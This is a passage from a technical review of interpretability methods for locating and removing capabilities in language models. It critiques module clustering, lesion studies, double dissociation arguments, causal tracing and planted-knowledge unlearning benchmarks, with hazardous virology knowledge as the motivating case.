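where ξ is the average activity of neurons on the prompts in their own module, and B is a balance score that favors modules of similar size. It moves each neuron to whichever module raises L the most, does the same for each prompt, and repeats until nothing changes.

The word "decoupled" in the title refers to the method's requirement that every neuron and every prompt belong to exactly one module. The modules therefore cannot overlap, even if the model's functions do. A heat map in the paper shows that each module's neurons are most active on that module's prompts, which is expected because the algorithm chooses modules to maximize this activity.

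Yu and colleagues used five other clustering methods as controls. They compared the methods by training a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activity of each module. The seven categories included coding, mathematics and translation, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. With 15 modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 82.4% of new prompts using their method, compared with 79.1% using k-means, the best of the others. The small gap between methods suggests that many groupings of neurons carry information about the topic. The paper does not test random groups of neurons, which would have shown how much of the 82.4% depends on finding modules at all. It also does not test an untrained model, which might also do well because the words of a prompt often give away its category.

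To name each module, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the prompts that activated it most and asked what they had in common. In an example with five modules, the answers were instructions that assign a role or task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Most of these are kinds of text rather than subjects. The request assumed that each set of prompts had something in common, which encourages a plausible name for any set. The researchers did not test the names by intervention, such as switching off the "programming" module to see whether the model could still program.

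The balance score, B, is a particular problem when the hazardous module is small. B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where size is the number of neurons times the number of prompts. Suppose that nine of ten modules are equal and the tenth has a tenth as many neurons and prompts as each of the others. B is then about a ninth of its value for an even division. The algorithm would accept the small module only if separating it made ξ about nine times higher, so it would almost certainly merge a small virology module with something larger.

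### Testing a candidate virology group

A search can find a virology group only if its inputs and labels distinguish virology from other subjects. Yu and colleagues put science, literature, geography and law into a single category called "knowledge". The 53 skills in the Llama study include no subjects, so a virology exam and a law exam would look the same if both required reading and reasoning. Neither study reported a virology module, but that isn't evidence that none exists.

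The label also needs checking in both directions, as Shilov and colleagues did for a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their lesion tests, 99.7% ended in "an". They then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and found that switching off six of its neurons changed most of the predictions. A group of neurons labeled "virology" could pass the first check and fail the second. If it handled only the names of virus families, every prompt that depended on it would concern viruses, but most virology questions would not depend on it, so deleting it would leave most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

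## Switching parts off and measuring the damage

A group of neurons can be active on every virology question even if the model could answer them without it. Researchers can test directly whether the model needs the group by switching it off (a lesion) and measuring what the model can no longer do. Neurologists have long drawn conclusions from brain injuries in the same way, but they have to work with the injuries their patients happen to have, while researchers can choose a lesion in a neural network, reverse it and try another.

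### The damage matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the abilities to measure, and divide the questions for each one into a selection set and a test set.
2. Use the selection sets to score every neuron (or head, expert or direction) for each ability, and pick the highest scorers.
3. Switch off the neurons picked for one ability, and measure how far performance falls on the test set for every ability.
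4. Switch them back on, and do the same for each of the other abilities.
5. Repeat the lesions with random neurons that match the picked ones in number, layer and activity, and subtract the average damage they do.

Each entry in the damage matrix is therefore

D(i, j) = drop in ability j after lesion i − average drop in ability j after matched random lesions

Here is an invented example, in percentage points of accuracy:

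| Neurons switched off | Virology | Immunology | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked for virology | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Picked for immunology | 6 | 29 | 0 |

Each lesion mainly harms its own subject, so the matrix shows a double dissociation, but it doesn't show a safe removal. If the model began at 70% on four-choice virology questions, losing 28 points leaves it at 42%, still well above chance. The eight-point loss on immunology would also exceed a three-point limit on harm to neighboring abilities. Without the immunology column, the virology lesion would have looked perfectly selective.

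### Zero, average or swapped activity

A researcher can switch a neuron off in several ways. Setting its activation to zero has the same effect as pruning it. But if the activation is nearly the same on every input, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it disrupts them even though the neuron carried no information about the question. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts keeps the constant and removes only the variation. The researcher can also replace it with the neuron's activation on a different prompt.

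The choice can decide the result, as Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered questions about the capitals of countries, with two options per question. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and measured the model's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these 12 look like neurons for knowledge of capitals.

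But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the margin did not change. Their activations typically varied by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53, so they were supplying a nearly constant signal and no detectable information about any particular country. A comparison with random neurons cannot reveal this, because random neurons may not supply such a signal.

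Swapping has its own bias, because it can add wrong information as well as remove the right information. Yavuz asked three slightly larger models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, who the main character is, and the models switched to "Simba". Across the three models, these swaps reversed the model's preference on 28 of 32 questions, while swapping random neurons never did. The swaps raised the wrong answer's score about as much as they lowered the right answer's. When Yavuz instead zeroed a separate set of 12 neurons, picked for their effect when zeroed, the right answer's score fell further and the wrong answer's rose less, though one model still switched to "Simba". Zeroing can therefore also favor the wrong answer, but it does not add activations from another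 question. Swapping is useful for learning what information neurons carry, but zeroing or averaging is a better guide to what pruning would achieve.

A fourth method overwrites a part's weights with random numbers. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used both this method and zeroing to imitate language disorders that follow brain injury. The overwritten part still produces output, so some of the damage may come from noise reaching the rest of the network rather than from the loss of the part's function.

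### How many parts to switch off

Researchers need to test lesions of different sizes, because one that is too small can miss a capability and one that is large enough harms all of them. At each size, they need to compare the loss in the target capability with the loss in the others.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) did this in *Dissecting Language Models*, an early attempt to remove a skill from language models by pruning. They gave each neuron the score

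score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the top 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores in the pruned model, and repeated this until none were left.

The main test was to remove programming ability while keeping the ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, reducing accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Programming was therefore partly separable from general text, but removing the later part of the skill did much more damage to general text than removing the first part.

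Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, and found this harder than removing programming as a whole. Separating hazardous virology from the rest of biology is more like removing only Python. Feed-forward neurons were usually a better target than the neurons inside attention heads, and deleting whole heads gave poorer results than either. They did not test whether the pruned models could relearn the removed skills.

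### Reused data and weak controls

A lesion study can show damage that does not exist if researchers select and test neurons on the same questions. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have no effect on virology scores, and that chance errors in measuring each neuron's effect have a standard deviation of one point. The ten neurons that seem to matter most will show an average drop of more than 2.5 points. On new questions, their average drop will be about zero. The new questions also need to differ from the selection questions in substance, not only in wording.

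Random neurons can be a poor control if they are less active than the neurons under test. Pochinkov and Schoots note that the activations of feed-forward neurons cluster around zero, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. If only a tenth of the random neurons are active on a question, switching off 1,000 of them amounts to switching off 100. Switching off a group picked for high activity would then do more damage even if its neurons were no more important than other active ones. Yavuz matched the random neurons to the picked ones by layer, and in the capitals experiment added a second control of highly active neurons with little estimated effect.

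Subtracting the control's effect can also shrink a result considerably. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a few neurons influence whether a model makes up answers. Switching off nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which leaves one point of the 2.4-point drop after subtraction. The significance test compared the model with the nine neurons switched off to the intact model, so it does not establish that the remaining one-point difference is real.

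### When other parts take over

Redundancy can make an important group look unimportant. Yavuz cites earlier work that found backup attention heads, which take over when a researcher switches off the main ones, and a "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a missing layer. For this reason, Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every round of pruning, but this worked only slightly better than pruning everything at once.

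Testing groups together can reveal a backup. If Δ is the damage from a lesion, the interaction between groups A and B is

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

If groups A and B store interchangeable copies of a capability, switching off both might lower the score by 40 points, while switching off either one alone would not lower it, so the interaction is 40 points. If the groups contribute separately, the interaction is zero.

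Yavuz measured all 4,096 combinations of each set of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* type of question, only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold. This is weak evidence against backups, because Yavuz picked neurons for their individual effects, and a backup that has no effect until the main copy fails would not have been picked.

Cavus and colleagues looked for possible substitute neurons without switching any off. They selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and 19 of these had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between the resulting sets was only 0.45 to 0.69 (1 would mean identical sets). Correlated neurons do not necessarily have the same function, but deleting only the selected ones could leave much of the same information in place.

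A lesion can also make a group look more special than it is. On 17 of the 28 questions where Yavuz's swap reversed the preference, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each reverse it alone. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was small, but on only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. It is easy to explain, though, because a model that only slightly prefers the right answer will change its answer after almost any relevant damage. A changed answer therefore does not mean that the lesion reached everything the model knew about the question.

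### Academic subjects and languages

Two studies from August 2026 used lesions to look for separate abilities in language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They divided text by subject (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code).

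For each neuron, they measured its average activity on the four kinds of text in a division and calculated each kind's share of the total. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for all four. Across the three models, none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for any subject, and at least 99% of them had no share above 38.8%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, so the models represented the subject clearly without having neurons devoted to it. By contrast, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had a share above 60% for a language.

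Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each kind of text. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those harms everything. They measured the damage to the model's performance on languages in nats, a logarithmic unit. Damage averaging x nats per token typically divides the probability the model gives the correct next token by eˣ.

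| Model | Damage to the neurons' own language (nats) | Average damage to the other three (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

A loss of 1.82 nats divides the probability by about 6, and a loss of 3.37 nats divides it by about 29. The other languages were almost unaffected. This is a strong separation, but the ratio that Armstrong and colleagues highlight, up to 595 to 1, expresses it poorly. The ratio is huge because its denominator, the damage to other languages, is nearly zero. If that damage had been 0.012 nats instead of 0.006 in Mistral-7B, the ratio would have halved, although the difference is too small to matter. In the other two models the denominator is negative, so the ratio has no clear meaning. Reporting the two kinds of damage side by side is better.

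The control was also weak, because Armstrong and colleagues used a single random set of neurons for each model and matched it in number but not in layer or activity, even though the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers. They also don't describe using separate text to pick the neurons and to test them. Neither problem is likely to explain damage this large and this specific to one language, but both matter more for the smaller effects.

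The subject lesions had smaller but not negligible effects. After subtracting the random control, a lesion lowered accuracy on its own subject by 12.1 to 18.1 points on average, depending on the model, and on the other subjects by 3.1 to 7.6 points. These figures show a partial separation, although Armstrong and colleagues call their matrices "flat" and elsewhere describe the damage as no different from random.

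They also report that switching off a subject's neurons never damaged that subject more than 2.4 times as much as the others. That cannot be true of the model that lost 3.1 points on other subjects, because it lost at least 12.1 points, or 3.9 times as much, on the neurons' own subject. Some of the damage was general, though, as switching off the neurons picked for elementary science harmed performance on all four subjects.

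The paper is also inconsistent about how concentrated the language abilities are. The introduction says 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the maximum damage, but the results section gives an average of 72%. The higher figure is close to the best case, Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the 2% lesion did 91.6% of the damage of a 20% lesion. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone planning to prune a language, and it means that more than a quarter of the possible damage depends on neurons outside the 2%.

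### The cost of removing code

Code looks almost perfectly separable in the language matrix, but the matrix doesn't cover mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues also tested mathematics, using 150 school-level word problems. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
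| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Switching off the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than the random lesion did. A developer who deleted these neurons to make a model worse at cyberattacks would also have removed much of its ability to solve mathematics problems written in ordinary English.

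The Qwen2.5-1.5B column shows the danger of using only one random lesion. That lesion raised the score from 30.7% to 36.0%, probably by chance, since 150 problems give a standard error of about four points. Measuring the code lesion's damage from the raised score makes the loss look larger, at 17.3 points instead of 12.0, yet Armstrong and colleagues call their results for this model conservative because they subtract that score. The average of many random lesions would be more reliable.

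### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks grouped by the kind of thinking they require. The four domains are language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain.

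Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. In one pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer.

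For each task, they picked the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative version of that task's prompt. Because the tasks differed, the results cannot come from testing the neurons on the same questions used to select them.

| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
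|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 same-domain task pairs. If all four domains count equally, the average drop within a domain is 19.1 points. For social reasoning alone, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant.

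Han and colleagues tried to rule out some simpler explanations. Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, which might make them use the same neurons. But grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains much better (adjusted Rand index of 0.78) than grouping them by the wording or meaning of their prompts (at most 0.39). They also applied the method to the smallest GPT-2 model, which can do the language tasks but not most of the reasoning ones. The method separated language from reasoning in that model, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

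These results fall far short of showing a removable module. The neuron sets for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), which means the tasks shared about 23% of the neurons picked for each. Tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, shared more. But the average overlap across formal reasoning, which also includes logic and code, was 14.2%, so a developer who deleted the neurons for an arithmetic task would leave most of those for a typical logic or code task.

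The drops also come from swapping, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the lesions on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the activations to zero or to their average instead. Damage within the formal domain fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeroing and 8.0 with averaging. Across all four domains, the two methods lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. The neurons still mattered more to their own domain than to others, but deleting them would leave most of the ability intact.

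Larger lesions do more damage but are less selective. When Han and colleagues swapped 5% of the neurons in the same model instead of 0.1%, the average drop within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6.

### How both studies can be right

Some of the two papers' results are similar, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. The physical reasoning lesions in Han and colleagues' study lowered scores by 16.0 points within the domain and 4.1 outside it. The subject lesions in Armstrong and colleagues' study lowered scores by 12.1 to 18.1 points on the targeted subject and 3.1 to 7.6 on others. The lesions differed too much in size and method for an exact comparison, but both sets of results show abilities that are only partly separate.

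Where the results differ, the studies compared different kinds of tasks. Biomedicine and history exams both require a model to read English, recall facts and choose an option, whereas arithmetic and judging someone's feelings have much less in common. A network could use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning but many of the same neurons to recall facts about different subjects.

The two teams also picked neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that are more active on one subject than on others. That test would miss a neuron that is equally active on every subject but affects the answers in only one. Han and colleagues' score includes a gradient, which can detect such an effect. Model size may also matter, because Han and colleagues' smallest model is more than three times the size of Armstrong and colleagues' largest.

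Armstrong and colleagues argue that the separation they found arises only where the training text uses different tokens, as Chinese and English do. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation they found keeps different computations from interfering when a model needs several at once. Neither group trained models to test its explanation. If either explanation is right, hazardous and harmless biology would be hard to separate, because they share most of their vocabulary and much of their reasoning.

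Neither study tested that separation. Armstrong and colleagues put anatomy, biology, chemistry and clinical knowledge into one biomedical category, so their matrix would not have shown a separate group of virology neurons. None of the tasks that Han and colleagues used, which include subject–verb agreement, addition and judging whether objects float, requires specialist biology. A relevant study would need separate rows and columns for hazardous virology and each of its harmless neighbors.

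### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one. If a lesion harms virology but spares introductory biology, the virology questions might just be harder, so that any general damage affects them first. If a second lesion harms introductory biology but spares virology, difficulty alone cannot easily explain both results.

Neuropsychologists have used this argument to infer that the mind has separate modules. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a classic example from reading disorders. One patient could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for known words and another for the rules of pronunciation.

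Experiments with small neural networks cast doubt on that inference. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) trained a network to map written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly harmed performance on abstract words, and damage to another set mainly harmed performance on concrete words. But both kinds of word used both sets, so neither set was a module for one kind. The sets did different jobs, and one of them refined partly formed meanings. Concrete words benefited more from that refinement because they had more features of meaning in the network.

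Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, used a network with no such division, which learned to form English plurals and past tenses through a single hidden layer. They made 1,065 separate lesions, each removing a random 3% of the connections. Performance after the lesions roughly followed a bell curve. Some lesions left irregular nouns nearly intact and badly harmed regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Anyone who saw only one network from each extreme might conclude that the two kinds of word had separate modules.

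Part of that variation must come from the small number of irregular nouns. The training set had only 26, and the intact network got 20 right, so each noun was worth five percentage points of its normal performance. The same could happen in a language model if a researcher tries hundreds of lesions, measures their effects on short tests, and reports the two most striking.

Bullinaria defends a more limited version of the original argument. He and Nick Chater had concluded that networks without modules produce only single dissociations, as long as the networks are large enough that no individual neuron acts as a module. In their simulations, regular words survived damage better than irregular ones, and the reverse did not occur. Bullinaria thinks he and Plaut disagree mostly about terminology, since Plaut's network did have parts with different roles. But Bullinaria's chapter also describes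 an exception, in which general damage to a network without modules produces a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. Chater concluded that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable guide to mental structure, and that each case needs to be judged with other evidence.

Bullinaria also describes how two lesions of different severity can produce a false double dissociation. Suppose two tasks, A and B, depend on the same neurons, but performance on A falls steadily as neurons are lost while performance on B holds up at first and then collapses. A mild lesion leaves the model better at B than at A, and a severe one does the reverse. Comparing the two lesions would suggest separate modules, even though the tasks share one. Testing both groups of neurons at several matched lesion sizes would expose the error.

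Juola and Plunkett found their extreme results by searching through random lesions after the fact. A researcher who picks neurons on one set of questions, predicts the damage and confirms the prediction on another set does not rely on such a search, and can use the spread of results from many random lesions to see how large a difference chance can produce. Plaut's objection is harder to avoid, because a group of neurons can matter more to one subject than to another while both subjects use it. But a developer who wants to delete the group needs to know how much of the hazardous capability remains after the lesion and how much else is lost, whether or not the group counts as a module.

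Bullinaria's simulations also suggest that lesion tests of hazardous knowledge could mislead. Networks learn rare and irregular items less securely and lose them first when damaged. Expert virology is rare in ordinary training text and full of exceptions, so general damage may well harm it more than introductory biology. A single dissociation between the two would then look like a successful removal of virology, even if random lesions of the same severity produced the same pattern. Ruling this out requires random lesions that match the targeted one in damage to introductory biology, not only in number of neurons. If the targeted lesion still harms virology much more than the random ones do, general fragility can't fully explain the result.

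## Checking localization methods against knowledge planted in known weights

A lesion study starts from a list of neurons chosen by a localization method. Suppose one method picks 500 neurons for virology by how active they are, and a second method, based on gradients, picks nearly the same 500. Both may simply favor active neurons. Treating the first list as correct and grading the second against it shows how similar the methods are, but not where the network stores virology. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure is circular, because there is no independent record of where the knowledge is stored.

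Switching the neurons off only partly tests whether they hold the facts. A neuron that responds to the word "poliovirus" may be essential for answering questions about polio even if other neurons hold the facts.

A researcher can test a localization method by planting knowledge in chosen weights. The researcher lets only those weights change while the model learns something new, and then checks whether the method finds them.

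### Causal tracing and where edits work

Researchers turned to planted knowledge after doubts arose about an influential method called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), introduced it to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. Run the model normally, so that it answers "Seattle", and record its activations.
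2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one recorded activation to its normal value.

The tracing effect is the resulting recovery:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer's output at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. These edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

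If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, where these edits are usually made, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

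Part of this result is a ceiling effect. The edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

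Their suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. That would be enough to correct a fact, but not to remove a hazardous one. A model could answer "Paris" because of an edit in layer 6 while layer 17 still supplied "Seattle", and a later change to the model might undo the override.

### Finding planted sentences

None of this shows whether a localization method finds the right place, because nobody knew where GPT-J stored its facts. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) planted information in weights they had chosen, so the right location was known. They used models trained on older text and 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the vectors that feed-forward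 neurons write to the residual stream. They trained only those vectors until the model had memorized the sentence, then tested whether five localization methods could find the corresponding neurons.

The table shows the percentage of planted neurons that each method found when the researchers had planted 1% and the method also picked 1%.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
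| Hard Concrete: learn a nearly on-or-off mask that keeps few neurons | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Slimming: learn a mask with graded values | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Integrated gradients: add up gradients as activations rise from zero | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Zero-out: switch off neurons one at a time | 4.1 | not tested |
| Activations: pick the neurons with the largest contributions | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 |

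Every method did better than chance. But each method picked as many neurons as there were planted ones, so even at the best score, 39.9%, about 60% of the picks were wrong and about 60% of the planted neurons were missed. Switching off neurons one at a time scored low, which is a reason for caution about lesion studies. When 1% of the neurons store a sentence together, losing any one of them probably makes little difference.

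Chang and colleagues also looked for text that the models had memorized in ordinary training. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete picked in the larger Pythia model made it forget 57.7% of the target text on average. This also damaged the model's memory of other passages, so the neurons were not specific to one text.

### Unlearning in the right weights and the wrong ones

A developer cares about finding the right weights only if working on them gives a better removal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested that directly, using 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They made 10% of the questions the forget set and proceeded in three steps:

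1. Train the whole model on the retain set, which gives a reference model.
2. Choose a random 10% of the feed-forward output vectors and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from this starting point, once changing only the planted vectors and once changing only a different random 10%.

The first version of step 3 simulates perfect localization, and the second simulates a complete miss. A method can always make a model forget more by damaging it more, so Lee and colleagues measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. They blended each unlearned model with the original in varying proportions and plotted the two quantities against each other. The area under that curve is larger when a model forgets much of the target knowledge and loses little else. Their second score was the amount of forgetting at the point where general performance had fallen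 to 95% of its original level.

Perfect localization brought no clear advantage. With an unlearning method called NPO, which penalizes the model for giving the forgotten answers, the average area in the Llama model was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, the right vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the wrong ones in seven. No p-value was below 0.3. Five random seeds per comparison may be too few to detect a small benefit, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007.

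Lee and colleagues then gave the unlearning a more exact target by training each feed-forward block to reproduce the reference model's outputs. Updating the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the vectors that had changed in step 2, although this target might have favored the changed vectors.

In a separate comparison without planted knowledge, three published localization methods did no better than random choice. For the Llama model, the area was 0.529 with random vectors and 0.525 with the best of the three methods. In two follow-up tests with other settings, that method did slightly better than random vectors on area but worse on the second score.

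When Lee and colleagues updated the wrong vectors in the experiment with planted knowledge, the planted vectors did not change. The good forgetting scores must therefore reflect changes elsewhere that suppressed or canceled the planted vectors' contribution. Lee and colleagues did not test whether retraining brought the answers back more easily in this case, which limits what the experiment shows about safety. Their results show that location barely affects how well a model appears to forget, but not whether it affects how long the forgetting lasts.

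### Planted records in LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test both precision and durability. They planted records of 1,200 invented people in two models from the open OLMo family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each record included an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's license number. The researchers excluded the weights in the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. They then divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the remaining weights.

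The training text mixed these records with general text. A passage about someone in group 3 could update only group 3's weights, while general text updated every weight. This gradient masking controlled where the records were stored without restricting what else the model learned. General abilities stayed close to those of the original models. The researchers also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but at those sizes neither model memorized the records well enough to use.

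Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set, so the weights to find make up 15% of those eligible. Boglioni and colleagues checked that these weights were not easy to spot. A classifier trained to detect the masks scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

To measure localization precision, they ask whether an unlearning method changes the forget groups' weights more than the others. Their measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forget weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. The simplest score is the size of the change. Suppose that a network has two forget weights, which change by 9 and 4, and three other weights, which change by 6, 2 and 1. Pairing each forget weight with each other weight gives six pairs:

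- The weight that changed by 9 beats all three others.
- The weight that changed by 4 beats two and loses to the one that changed by 6.

The AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1. Ties count as half, so changing every weight by the same amount gives 0.5.

A method can also score near 0.5 even when its changes are well targeted. If it changes 2% of the forget weights and nothing else, the AUC is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. This can affect methods that edit only a few matrices. Boglioni and colleagues checked for it by measuring precision only within the edited parts, and the scores did not improve. They also tried several other scores, such as whether a change reversed what the planting had done, and reported the highest AUC for each method.

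They tested three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit builds on the editing method of Meng and colleagues and changes feed-forward matrices in five early layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules that the forget and retain sets would change differently. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change any weight, and its penalty fades as the model stops giving the forgotten answer. For comparison, an "oracle" was given the list of forget weights and changed only those. Its simple objective, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

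The table shows the results for email addresses. The third and fourth columns give the percentage of correct-answer tokens that each model still produced, and the last column gives the change in MMLU score, in points.

| Model and method | AUC | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
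| 1B, oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B, oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

The oracle could change only the forget weights, so its high AUC is guaranteed. The main finding is that the other methods scored low. SimNPO made the smaller model forget most of the addresses, but a randomly chosen forget weight changed more than a randomly chosen other weight barely more than half the time.

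Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the unlearning lasted by training each model briefly on other people's records and asking again about 100 people in the forget set. The training adjusted only the last two blocks, which held no planted records, and did not include the forgotten answers. Any answers that came back must therefore have survived the unlearning. A large share of the email addresses in the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a smaller share after SimNPO and the smallest after the oracle. Before this test, MemFlex and the oracle had looked equally good at forgetting in the 7B model.

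### What else could explain the oracle's advantage

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But the oracle differed from the other methods in both the weights it targeted and its objective. They do not report running gradient difference on an equally large set of wrong weights, so the advantage could come from the objective, from limiting the update to 15% of the weights, or from the location. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison and saw no benefit from targeting the right location, though they did not test durability.

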